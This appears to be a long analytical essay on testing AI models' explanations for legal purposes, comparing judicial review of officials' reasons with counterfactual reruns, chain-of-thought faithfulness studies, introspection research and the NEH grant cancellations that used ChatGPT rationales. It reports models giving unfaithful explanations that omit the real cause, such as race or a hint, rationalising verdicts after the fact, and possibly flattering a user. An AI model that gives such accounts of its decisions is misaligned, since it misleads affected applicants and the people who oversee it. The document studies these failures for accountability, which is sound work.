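McNemar's test uses only the flipped pairs. The following counts are illustrative, chosen to match the published effect. Suppose the model approved only the minority-religion version in 226 pairs and only the majority-religion version in 133. In the other 2,141 pairs, it made the same decision twice. Then:

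- effect = (226 − 133) / 2,500 = 93 / 2,500 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points;
- test statistic = (226 − 133)² / (226 + 133) = 8,649 / 359 ≈ 24.1.

If religion made no difference, the 359 flips should split roughly evenly, about 180 each way, and a statistic of 24.1 or more would occur less than once in a million tries. That probability is far below any threshold the researchers used, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

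A court hearing a discrimination claim would rarely have evidence this strong, because these applications differ, at least in theory, only in religion. The evidence from Flowers's six trials was statistically even more lopsided, but the prospective jurors the prosecutor struck differed from those he accepted in many ways, any of which might have explained his choices.

### Exact twins

The same paper has a pair of loan applications that resembles the comparators in *Foster*, where a prosecutor struck a Black woman for being divorced but accepted divorced white people. The applicant in both is Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor who gives his income as $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it for suspected fraud, calling the income "exceptionally high for a janitor". When it described him as African American, the model called the same income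 strong and approved the loan. The two applications differed only in race, whereas in *Foster* the state could point to other differences between the people it struck and the people it accepted.

The nearest equivalent for human decision-makers is a field experiment in which researchers send employers similar CVs under different names. A well-known 2004 American study, cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, found a 50% gap in callbacks between white-sounding and Black-sounding names. An employer who received two versions of the same CV would probably notice, so researchers have to vary the CVs or send them to different employers. With a model, researchers can test each version in a separate conversation, where the other version isn't visible, and run thousands of trials at relatively little cost.

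The paired applications are less exact comparisons than they look. The sentence about Miguel Garcia's religion made him a Hindu, which is unusual for someone with a Hispanic name. Janitors earning $156,564 are also unusual, and a model may behave strangely when an application is unusual. Edits can also change more than they should. In the paper's example for formal English, the casual version asks for money to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one asks for a "much-needed" vacation that will allow the applicant's family to recharge. The edit made the language more formal but also added a family, so any effect might come from either change.

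Some facts can't be changed without changing others. Suppose a tester suspects that a model refused Olivares because he is Venezuelan, and changes his nationality to American. An American would not have needed clearance as a foreign pilot, and the US could not lawfully have deported him. Changing his nationality to French avoids both problems, but his past in Aruba and Massachusetts may then suggest a somewhat different life. Courts have a similar difficulty with real comparators, except that in the AI test the tester creates the differences.

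A finding of no effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the search can test only the factors that a person or model proposed. Information about a forbidden factor may remain in the file after the explicit mention is removed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warned that AI systems can easily reconstruct traits such as age and gender from shopping habits or medical records. To detect this, investigators need to know the traits that the system was not supposed to have.

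### From the average to one applicant

Arcuschin and colleagues measured an average over many applicants, whereas a court usually considers one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote that statistical evidence about a system cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. The illustrative loan figures show how badly such evidence can fail when applied to one applicant.

Models usually select tokens partly at random, so the same application may succeed in one run and fail in the next. That may be why 133 of the flips went against the general trend. If belonging to a minority religion never hurt an applicant, and random flips were equally likely in both directions, then about 133 of the 226 flips in favour of minority religions were also random and only 93 resulted from religion. An applicant who lost under the majority religion and whose twin succeeded could therefore show only a 41%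 chance that religion was responsible, while an ordinary civil case requires more than 50%.

He can improve his evidence by running his own file many times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) run every prompt they investigate many times. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to explain a program with a small function that generated random numbers. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which leaves little doubt that the original names caused it.

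If a model refused Olivares's file in 26 of 30 runs and an identical French pilot's in 1 of 30, that would be much better evidence than a single pair, and better than almost anything a court could learn about Vara. A small effect is much harder to tie to one case. To reliably detect a difference of 3.7 points on a borderline file, an investigator would need roughly 3,000 runs of each version. Even then, he would have shown that religion slightly raised the chance of refusal, not that it caused the refusal the applicant received. But an average of 3.7 points may hide a few borderline files on which religion almost entirely determines the outcome, and reruns would be very useful to those applicants.

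Karvonen and colleagues also filter out experiments in which an edit changes several things at once, and behaviour so unstable that any small change in wording affects it, as when a story's heroine changes from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. A court should distrust both kinds of result. Before blaming a forbidden factor, an investigator should make some edits that ought not to matter and see how often these change the outcome too.

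### Leaving something out

If an explanation omits a factor that changed the answer, the rest of it may still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which regards many omissions as mere incompleteness, found that many chains of thought judged unfaithful by hint experiments pass other tests of faithfulness. It also found that a hint can influence an answer partly by changing the chain of thought, even when the text never mentions the hint. The written steps then help produce the answer, rather than being added after the model has already reached it.

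To show that many omissions are only due to brevity, the paper measured the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, the chance for the hint about the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance for the black squares and the attached data. The paper treats a rise as a sign of incompleteness, since the chance should stay flat if an explanation is truly unfaithful.

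This seems too generous, because the figure will rise for any model that mentions the hint occasionally. If a model mentioned it with a 13% chance on each attempt, independently and for every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89%. An applicant normally receives one refusal letter, so it helps him little that another of the 16 possible letters would have given the true reason.

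*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a more useful account. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, and a hidden influence can nudge them while leaving each step plausible. Looking for logical holes will therefore often fail to reveal the influence. Andre Thompson's applications are an example, since a lender could reasonably find a janitor's large income either reassuring or suspicious. People probably reason this way too. An official who dislikes an applicant may read every doubtful fact against him without writing down the dislike, or perhaps even noticing it.

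In such a case, the debts or the suspicious income may be real grounds for refusal. The explanation is incomplete, and it is false if it presents those grounds as sufficient. Schauer allows that other reasons can outweigh the original one in a later case, so a lender who rejects one applicant for his debts may approve another with the same debts and better prospects. But when two applications differ only in the fact the model didn't mention, only that fact can outweigh the debts. And under the law Justice Kagan relied on in *Mullin*, a forbidden factor need only be one factor among several, so the true parts of the explanation would be no defence.

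### When the hint takes work to use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a more optimistic argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when it has to, rather than as an account of how the model thinks. On this view, a model has little need to write down a simple hint, but it has to work through a complicated one in writing.

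METR repeated Anthropic's experiment on two Claude models and a Qwen model, using maths problems the models could not solve and 131 clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to use. The problems had no multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. METR had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not use many of them more than 85% of the time. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

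METR used a lenient standard in these runs. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the explanation includes every step of the calculation. It is unfaithful by the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. An official who gave a false reason for a refusal would likewise get little credit for correct arithmetic. METR found that models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard, even with complex clues.

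METR also built a detector, a language model that read each problem and chain of thought without being told whether there had been a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, even though models often failed to mention them. Such a detector can help catch a model cheating at maths, because a reader can check whether the working leads to the answer. It is less help with a loan decision, because reasonable arguments can support either approval or refusal, so a reader has no missing proof to notice. A model can also use religion, gender or nationality at least as easily as the simplest clue.

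### Explanations that predict behaviour

The strongest evidence that models' explanations are faithful comes from treating them as predictions, as Schauer's account suggests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict, with and without the explanation, how that model would answer a question about a similar person who differed in one or two respects.

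The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides. If the predictors' accuracy is A without the explanation and B with it, the score is (B − A) / (1 − A). For example, if they are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Perfect explanations would score 100%, and misleading ones could score below zero.

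Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped predict what it would do next, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones, though those explanations would be just as plausible. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack, which may be surprising given the doubts raised by earlier experiments.

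Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. A reader relying on that principle would have predicted that it would also let the car continue if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

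Such failures mostly concerned facts other than protected traits. In predictions of people's incomes, the models' explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed than when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated information, and that they are not trying to hide social bias.

The benefit may also depend on the task. Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions with a fixed set of features, where an explanation can name the two or three that mattered and a reader knows how to use them. A simple licence application is probably similar, but a long file of letters and medical reports is not. Karvonen and colleagues used more varied prompts, mostly from real conversations. Training models to explain their own behaviour on these prompts gave mixed results. Training models to predict whether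 a particular edit would change their behaviour worked better.

Even a high score would not show that an explanation had disclosed a forbidden factor. In the illustrative loan figures, someone who predicted that changing an applicant's religion would never change the decision would be right in 2,141 of 2,500 pairs (about 86%). Telling her that the model slightly favours minority religions would hardly improve her predictions. Leaving religion out of the explanation would therefore barely lower its score, even though some applicants lost their loans because of their religion.

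## Looking inside the decision-maker: officials' minds and models' internals

Rerunning a model with one fact changed shows what affects its answers, but not how it computes them. Researchers can study that by examining the model's internal computation. A court's closest equivalent is to have an official questioned under oath about how she decided. American courts have mostly refused to allow this since 1941, when a dispute over livestock fees reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time.

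### The Secretary in the witness box

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies, which were private firms, sued. During the case they charged more than the new rates and paid the excess into court, where it grew to over half a million dollars. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the Secretary's order for procedural defects, and he criticised the ruling in a letter to the New York Times. A year later he set the same rates again for the disputed period.

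The firms accused him of bias, and the trial court let them question him at length. They asked whom he had consulted and how closely he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages plus thousands of pages of exhibits. They also emphasized a memo he had disregarded, in which one of his officials had raised points in the firms' favour.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter upheld the order and wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that the Secretary's work resembled a judge's, and that questioning a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility". He added that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

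Justice Marshall (1971), in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, explained when a court may question officials about how they reached a decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but he never explained why he thought there was none. In court, the government relied on affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, which Marshall dismissed as post hoc rationalisations. If officials made findings when they decided, as in *Morgan*, challengers need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they can ask about the officials' thinking. Without such findings, questioning the officials may be the only way to review the decision.

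The bad-faith exception is hard to use, because the best evidence of bad faith may come from the very questioning that the exception would allow. Even the challengers in the census case never got to question Wilbur Ross. Olivares would probably have had an easier time getting to question officials, because TSA's email contained almost no findings.

### Why courts rarely ask

Frankfurter's stated ground was respect for the agency's independence. Three further arguments support the rule, though his opinion doesn't spell them out.

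In 1991 a federal appeals court applied *Morgan* to Danny Wall, a regulator who had put a Kansas savings association under outside control. Wall had answered all of the association's questions except five about his own thinking and his subordinates' recommendations. A trial judge held him in contempt for refusing to answer those, but the appeals court set the order aside because nobody had accused him of misconduct. The government can also often withhold internal advice under the deliberative process privilege, because staff give franker advice when they don't expect to see it in court.

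Questioning officials also takes a lot of time and effort. By the time Wall testified, the association's lawyers had questioned many of his agency's employees and obtained thousands of records. A cabinet secretary who had to defend every order in person would have little time for other work.

The testimony may also reveal little. An official who concealed her reason when she decided can conceal it again in court, and an honest official may not know what influenced her.

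### What people can tell about their own choices

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case for this last doubt in 1977. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

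In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, in this case "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. A court would have no cause to suspect such plausible reasons.

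Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that they were bad at picking them, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did have one.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in 13% of 354 such trials. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%.

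Some participants gave reasons that could not have been true, such as saying they liked a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde and been handed the other photograph. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. So a judge might watch a sincere witness closely and still learn nothing about whether her reason was the real one. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea, where participants detected no more than a third of the swaps.

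More recent work has found people's reports of their reasons to be more accurate. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies with 1,144 people. In the main studies, each participant chose 100 times between two homes or two films that varied on nine attributes, such as size or plot, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participant's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly together. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

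Weighing a conviction against an old suspicion is much more like choosing a home than choosing between identical stockings, so an official may well know how much each counted. But an official who reads a file less charitably because the applicant is Venezuelan may be as unaware of that influence as the shoppers were of the stockings' position. *Morgan* therefore shields some testimony that would have been quite informative, though probably not about the influences challengers most want to uncover.

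The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the stocking study. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a pilot who wants to know what caused his refusal.

### Are models held to a standard that people fail?

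The law has several safeguards against people giving unreliable accounts of their reasons. So even if courts accept some false reasons that people give sincerely, it is not necessarily unfair to reject a model's explanation because it could be unfaithful. It would be unfair, however, to demand a complete account of a model's reasoning, since no official could supply one.

One of these is liability. Vara signed her declaration under threat of prosecution for perjury. The threat discourages lying, but it can't make someone like the shopper notice an influence she is unaware of. A model can't be punished, but an agency or developer can be made to pay for the model's unlawful decisions, which gives them a reason to test it.

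Appeals don't depend on the first decision-maker's self-knowledge, because somebody else looks at the file. They work best if the second person doesn't share the first one's prejudices. An appeal from a model to another copy of itself offers no such protection, because if the model slightly favours applicants from minority religions, the copy will too.

Cross-examination can expose contradictions and gaps, and managers regularly face it in employment trials. The objection has some force here, because *Morgan* largely exempts government officials from cross-examination. Even so, courts reviewing officials' decisions rely on documents from the time and on comparators as well as on the officials' word. Anyone can question a model further, but this only produces more text, and the model faces no penalty for contradicting itself.

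It can be fair to hold models and officials to the same standard, whether the stated reason is true enough for its purpose, and still require different evidence from each. A model's own word deserves less weight than an official's because there are fewer safeguards on its accuracy. But investigators can get far better evidence from other sources about a model than about an official, so it isn't a double standard to ask for it.

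### Which protections lapse

Most of the arguments against examining officials' minds are much weaker for models. A model holds no public office, so examining it doesn't insult a coequal institution, although a court that ordered months of experiments over every refusal would still interfere with the agency. A model also won't give more guarded advice after a court examines it, unless its developer trains it to.

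A model has no deliberative privilege of its own. An agency might claim the privilege for the prompts its officials typed into a model, but challengers in a dispute over cancelled humanities grants obtained such prompts through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Investigators can examine a copy of the model without interrupting the agency's work, whereas questioning a cabinet secretary takes her away from her duties. But a company that owns the model may object that its workings are a trade secret.

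Of the arguments against questioning officials about their reasoning, only doubt about testimony gets stronger when applied to models. A model's account of itself may be less reliable than an official's, but investigators don't have to rely on that account alone. There seems little reason to require a strong showing of bad faith before they rerun the model on a case file.

### Reading, altering and tracing

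For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers as its input. Researchers can save these numbers, change them and follow their effects.

The simplest method is to read information from the model's activations. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model infers that applicants are Venezuelan from clues such as schools and addresses when their files don't state their nationality. She runs the model on a few thousand files from applicants whose nationality she knows and saves the activations at one layer. She then fits a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, choosing weights that make the total high for Venezuelans and low for everyone else. Researchers call this formula a linear probe. If it also sorts new files correctly, the layer contains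 information about nationality.

That doesn't show that the model used the information. Vara knew Olivares's nationality too, and may have given it no weight. The probe might also have detected only the clues in the file. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted those labels as well as the models did.

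To test causation, an investigator has to alter the activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate the standard method, activation patching, with capital cities:

1. Give the model "Paris is the capital of", and it answers "France".
2. Give it "Rome is the capital of", and save the activations at a chosen word and layer.
3. Run the Paris sentence again, but overwrite the activations at that point with the saved ones.
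4. If the answer changes to "Italy", the activations at that point affected it.

An investigator could likewise copy activations from the model's run on a French pilot's file into its run on Olivares's. If the refusal became an approval, some difference between the two pilots' activations would have caused the change. The text of Olivares's file stays the same, so this method doesn't create an odd applicant whose nationality no longer fits the rest of his life. But the copied activations may also encode other things the model associates with France.

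Tracing goes further and maps how parts of the model feed into one another to produce an answer. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

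The explanation is a sound justification, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. The model presumably learnt to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learnt to add in whatever way helped it predict text.

A licence decision is much more complex than two-digit addition, however. Anthropic reported at the time that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Even for those, the method captured only part of the computation. A person could need hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and Olivares's file would have been much longer.

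### Training models to report on themselves

Because tracing is so slow, researchers have tried training models to describe their own computations accurately. Li and colleagues ran the hint experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, adding a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

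On this test, the trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time and the untrained model 8.9%. The untrained model reported that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the hint mattered in about half. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 58.1% after the same training. These results fit Mayne and colleagues' finding that models have some inside information about themselves.

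An applicant would like to ask almost the same question, whether the answer would have been different without the sentence about his nationality. Li and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, people must always check such reports against more rigorous methods. To check a report about one known factor, an investigator would have to rerun the file without that factor, and then she would hardly need the report. The reports would be more useful for choosing which of hundreds of possible factors to test.

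*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they learned in training. This could help an investigator find out whether a model generally favours some applicants, though it wouldn't show why one applicant lost. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) trains models to answer questions about their internal states whose answers researchers can check objectively. It cautions that the training may change how the models behave, in which case a court would be questioning a somewhat different model from the one that made the decision. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the original model unchanged and training a copy to describe it, so the descriptions come from the copy rather than the original.

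Without special training, small models seem to be bad at reporting changes to their own computations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. He included sham runs, in which he altered nothing, so that a model could not score well by always answering yes. None of the eight did better than chance. But the activations contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. Linear probes detected the alterations from the activations with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, where guessing would give 50%.

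A model that Ferrara trained for this task identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. His models had at most 15 billion parameters, and he leaves open what larger ones can do. Anthropic had earlier reported that its Claude models could sometimes detect such changes.

### A correct report can still be a guess

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to describe themselves often rely on signals that are correlated with an internal state, so their reports are not caused by the state itself. They call this causal bypass. Similarly, a clerk who reports the office temperature by looking at the calendar will be about right on most days but will miss a broken boiler.

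Researchers trained hundreds of models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. Ordinary training produced accurate reports. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value and left the text unchanged. A model that was reading the neuron should have reported the new value, but many did not, especially for neurons in the later layers.

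Their check therefore requires the report to be accurate when the model runs normally and to follow the internal state when somebody alters it. If the report is accurate but doesn't follow such changes, it is a guess based on other clues. A model that meets only the second requirement can detect tampering but can't read its ordinary states.

Tang and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to overwrite values at random during training and teach the models to report the new ones. The training greatly improved the models' results on the second part of the check and made their ordinary reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to words at other positions, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

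Causal bypass would be a serious problem in law. A model trained on thousands of refusals might learn that applicants with drug convictions usually fail because of the convictions. It would then give the conviction as the reason for refusing Olivares, and for most such applicants it would be right. But if his nationality had been the deciding factor, the report would be wrong in the sort of case that ends up in court. High average accuracy is therefore not enough, and somebody has to show that the report would have changed if the real reason had been different.

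Some researchers ask for more than this before they call a report introspective. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must stay internal, so the model can't infer its state by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own, not merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues similarly want evidence that a model monitors its states. They used prompts to push models towards a concept, without editing the activations, and four open models often mistook this for internal tampering. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

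A court can probably do without the last of the four criteria. It needs to know whether nationality affected the refusal, and an accurate report that depends on the right cause would help even if the model had nothing that could be called self-awareness.

### Several routes to the same answer

Every check on a self-report depends on some other method, which also needs checking. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what individual features inside a model respond to, using automatically generated labels as the correct answers. The trained models' descriptions scored higher than the labels on one measure, partly because some of the labels were wrong. Altering a model can also mislead, because a crude change may change the answer simply by disrupting the computation. Ferrara proposes comparing each alteration with a random one that does equal damage, but he fully managed this for only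 one of his eight models.

Even a well-run experiment can miss a cause. Suppose an investigator disables the part of a model that carries an applicant's nationality, and the model still refuses Olivares. His nationality could still have contributed to the original refusal. Ferrara notes that when researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate, which is known as the Hydra effect. Another part of the model might have derived his nationality from his birthplace and had the same influence on the answer. Or nationality and the conviction might both have counted in the original run, with the conviction alone being enough for a refusal.

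An investigator can reduce these risks by combining methods that fail in different ways. If editing the file, patching the activations and tracing the computation all point to nationality, all three are unlikely to be wrong. Proving that nationality had no influence is much harder, because the investigator would have to rule out every route by which it could have reached the answer, and current methods reveal only some of them. For now, internal evidence is better suited to proving that a forbidden factor played a part than to clearing an agency that denies it.

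## Reasons drafted by a model and signed by an official

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The letters bore the name of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but he had not written them or typed the signature, and he did not know that ChatGPT had supplied many of the reasons for choosing those grants. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh did most of the work on the cancellations. Both belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created to cut spending, and neither had any experience of awarding grants. Federal judge Colleen McMahon set out these facts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, when she ruled the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026.

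### A prompt that put the answer first

NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he looked for them among those the staff had marked as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet, always with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..."

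ChatGPT had no other information. Fox did not define DEI for it and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never looked at the grant applications or the NEH reviewers' written comments on them.

One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War. ChatGPT answered yes, because the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". Another was for a study of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT again answered yes, gave a summary of the study that had nothing to do with diversity, and added "#DEI".

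The order of the prompt matters because each token that a model writes depends on the text before it. Write x for the prompt and the grant description, v for the verdict and e for the explanation. The program then works in two steps:

1. It selects v using the probabilities P(v | x).
2. It selects e using the probabilities P(e | x, v).

The model generates the explanation only at the second step, when "Yes." is already part of the text it is continuing, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. If Fox had asked for the explanation first, the program would have used P(e | x) to generate the explanation and then P(v | x, e) to generate the verdict, and the verdict could at least have depended on the reasoning.

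An explanation written this way may still be true. The victims' race probably did lead to the "Yes" for the Colfax film, since little else in the description relates to DEI. But the format requires an explanation even when the model has no good ground for its verdict, as with the plastics study. A simple experiment would be to replace "Yes." with "No." and let the model continue. If it then explained just as smoothly that the study was about industrial history, its explanations would show mainly that it can defend either answer. The people who gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had actually rejected did much the same. Some models write a chain of thought before their visible answer, which would help a little, but Fox's spreadsheet would still have contained only the 120-character answer.

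McMahon suspected that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. She had no experiment to support her suspicion. If Fox opened a new conversation for each grant, the repetition could not have affected ChatGPT's answers, although the words "at all" invite a yes even when someone asks only once. ChatGPT also answered "No" about some grants, so it was not agreeing automatically.

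Outsiders could test her suspicion by running the same descriptions through ChatGPT again with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) that the court has released the spreadsheet of DOGE's review. The results would be most informative if the same version of ChatGPT were still available.

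The spreadsheet contains something close to a comparator. ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American war veterans, with the explanation that it would recognise their contributions. It did not flag a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, with the explanation that this "focuses on veterans". The two programmes differed in several ways, so the comparison is loose. But the flagged programme also focused on veterans, which suggests that this focus was not the real reason ChatGPT treated them differently.

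### The letter, the spreadsheet and the criterion

The people who lost their grants saw none of these explanations. They received form letters saying that the grant no longer served NEH's "needs and priorities", that it materially failed to comply with its own terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The claim about compliance was apparently made up, since nobody had checked whether any recipient had broken the terms. The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI. Like Olivares after TSA's final email, the recipients had almost nothing specific to rebut.

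Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the lists he used to select grants. He described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not name any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McDonald looked at the lists and emailed Fox on 1 April that NEH should keep funding projects where the rationale made clear that they had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald later agreed under oath that several of the rationales made no sense, including the claim that digitising books with movable flaps promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

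Neither the letters nor the rationales fully explain which grants were cancelled. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. But he had also sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants" on the day they first met, and McDonald understood that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 grants awarded under Biden survived. Officials had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, and the other 420 or so did not have that label. These figures come from several lists and may not match exactly, but they suggest that officials also cancelled about nine in ten of the unmarked grants.

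A "Yes" from ChatGPT was therefore enough to get a grant cancelled, and a "No" gave very little protection. The reason "We cancelled it because it relates to DEI" would score well on the sufficiency measure of faithfulness but badly on comprehensiveness, because most of these grants would probably have been cancelled anyway.

The rationales also fit the timing rule awkwardly. They explain ChatGPT's verdicts after the fact, but they existed before the government cancelled anything, and officials used them to decide what to cancel. They therefore cannot show why ChatGPT answered "Yes", but they are good evidence of what DOGE was looking for.

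### From 27 documents to 3,700

The challengers obtained this evidence only after a dispute over the record. The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH. The documents did not show who had chosen the grants or how, and they contained nothing about DOGE's role, the keyword searches or ChatGPT.

In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete because it left out the material that had informed the decision. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed the challengers to seek further evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the challengers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. McMahon concluded that the government had wrongly represented the first set as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith. The first record in the census case had also been incomplete.

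All three men had used Signal, a messaging app, and the app had automatically deleted their messages, so some evidence was permanently lost. McMahon refused to impose sanctions because the challengers had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

ChatGPT's answers survived, apparently because Fox kept them in a spreadsheet. If he had used a chat window and saved only a list of grants to cancel, there might have been little evidence to find. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) calls the exchange a smoking gun of a kind extremely rare in constitutional cases. The prosecutors' notes in *Foster* were similar evidence. Officials who have read McMahon's ruling may be more careful about what they type and leave less evidence of this kind.

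### What the judge decided

McMahon found against the government on three grounds:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, because officials cancelled grants for viewpoints they associated with DEI and for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the equal protection part of the Fifth Amendment, because officials used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants.
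- DOGE had no authority from Congress to select or cancel NEH grants at all.

She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and permanently barred it from enforcing the cancellations. She did not order it to pay the grants, which would be a matter for a different court.

The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful whether her court could hear that claim, and the challengers would have gained nothing more by winning it. Her ruling is not a precedent for treating a decision as arbitrary because a chatbot wrote the reasons. But her comments make it fairly easy to guess how she would have ruled. She wrote that it was "simply impossible to know what to say" about a rationale that cited the well-being of trainee health workers.

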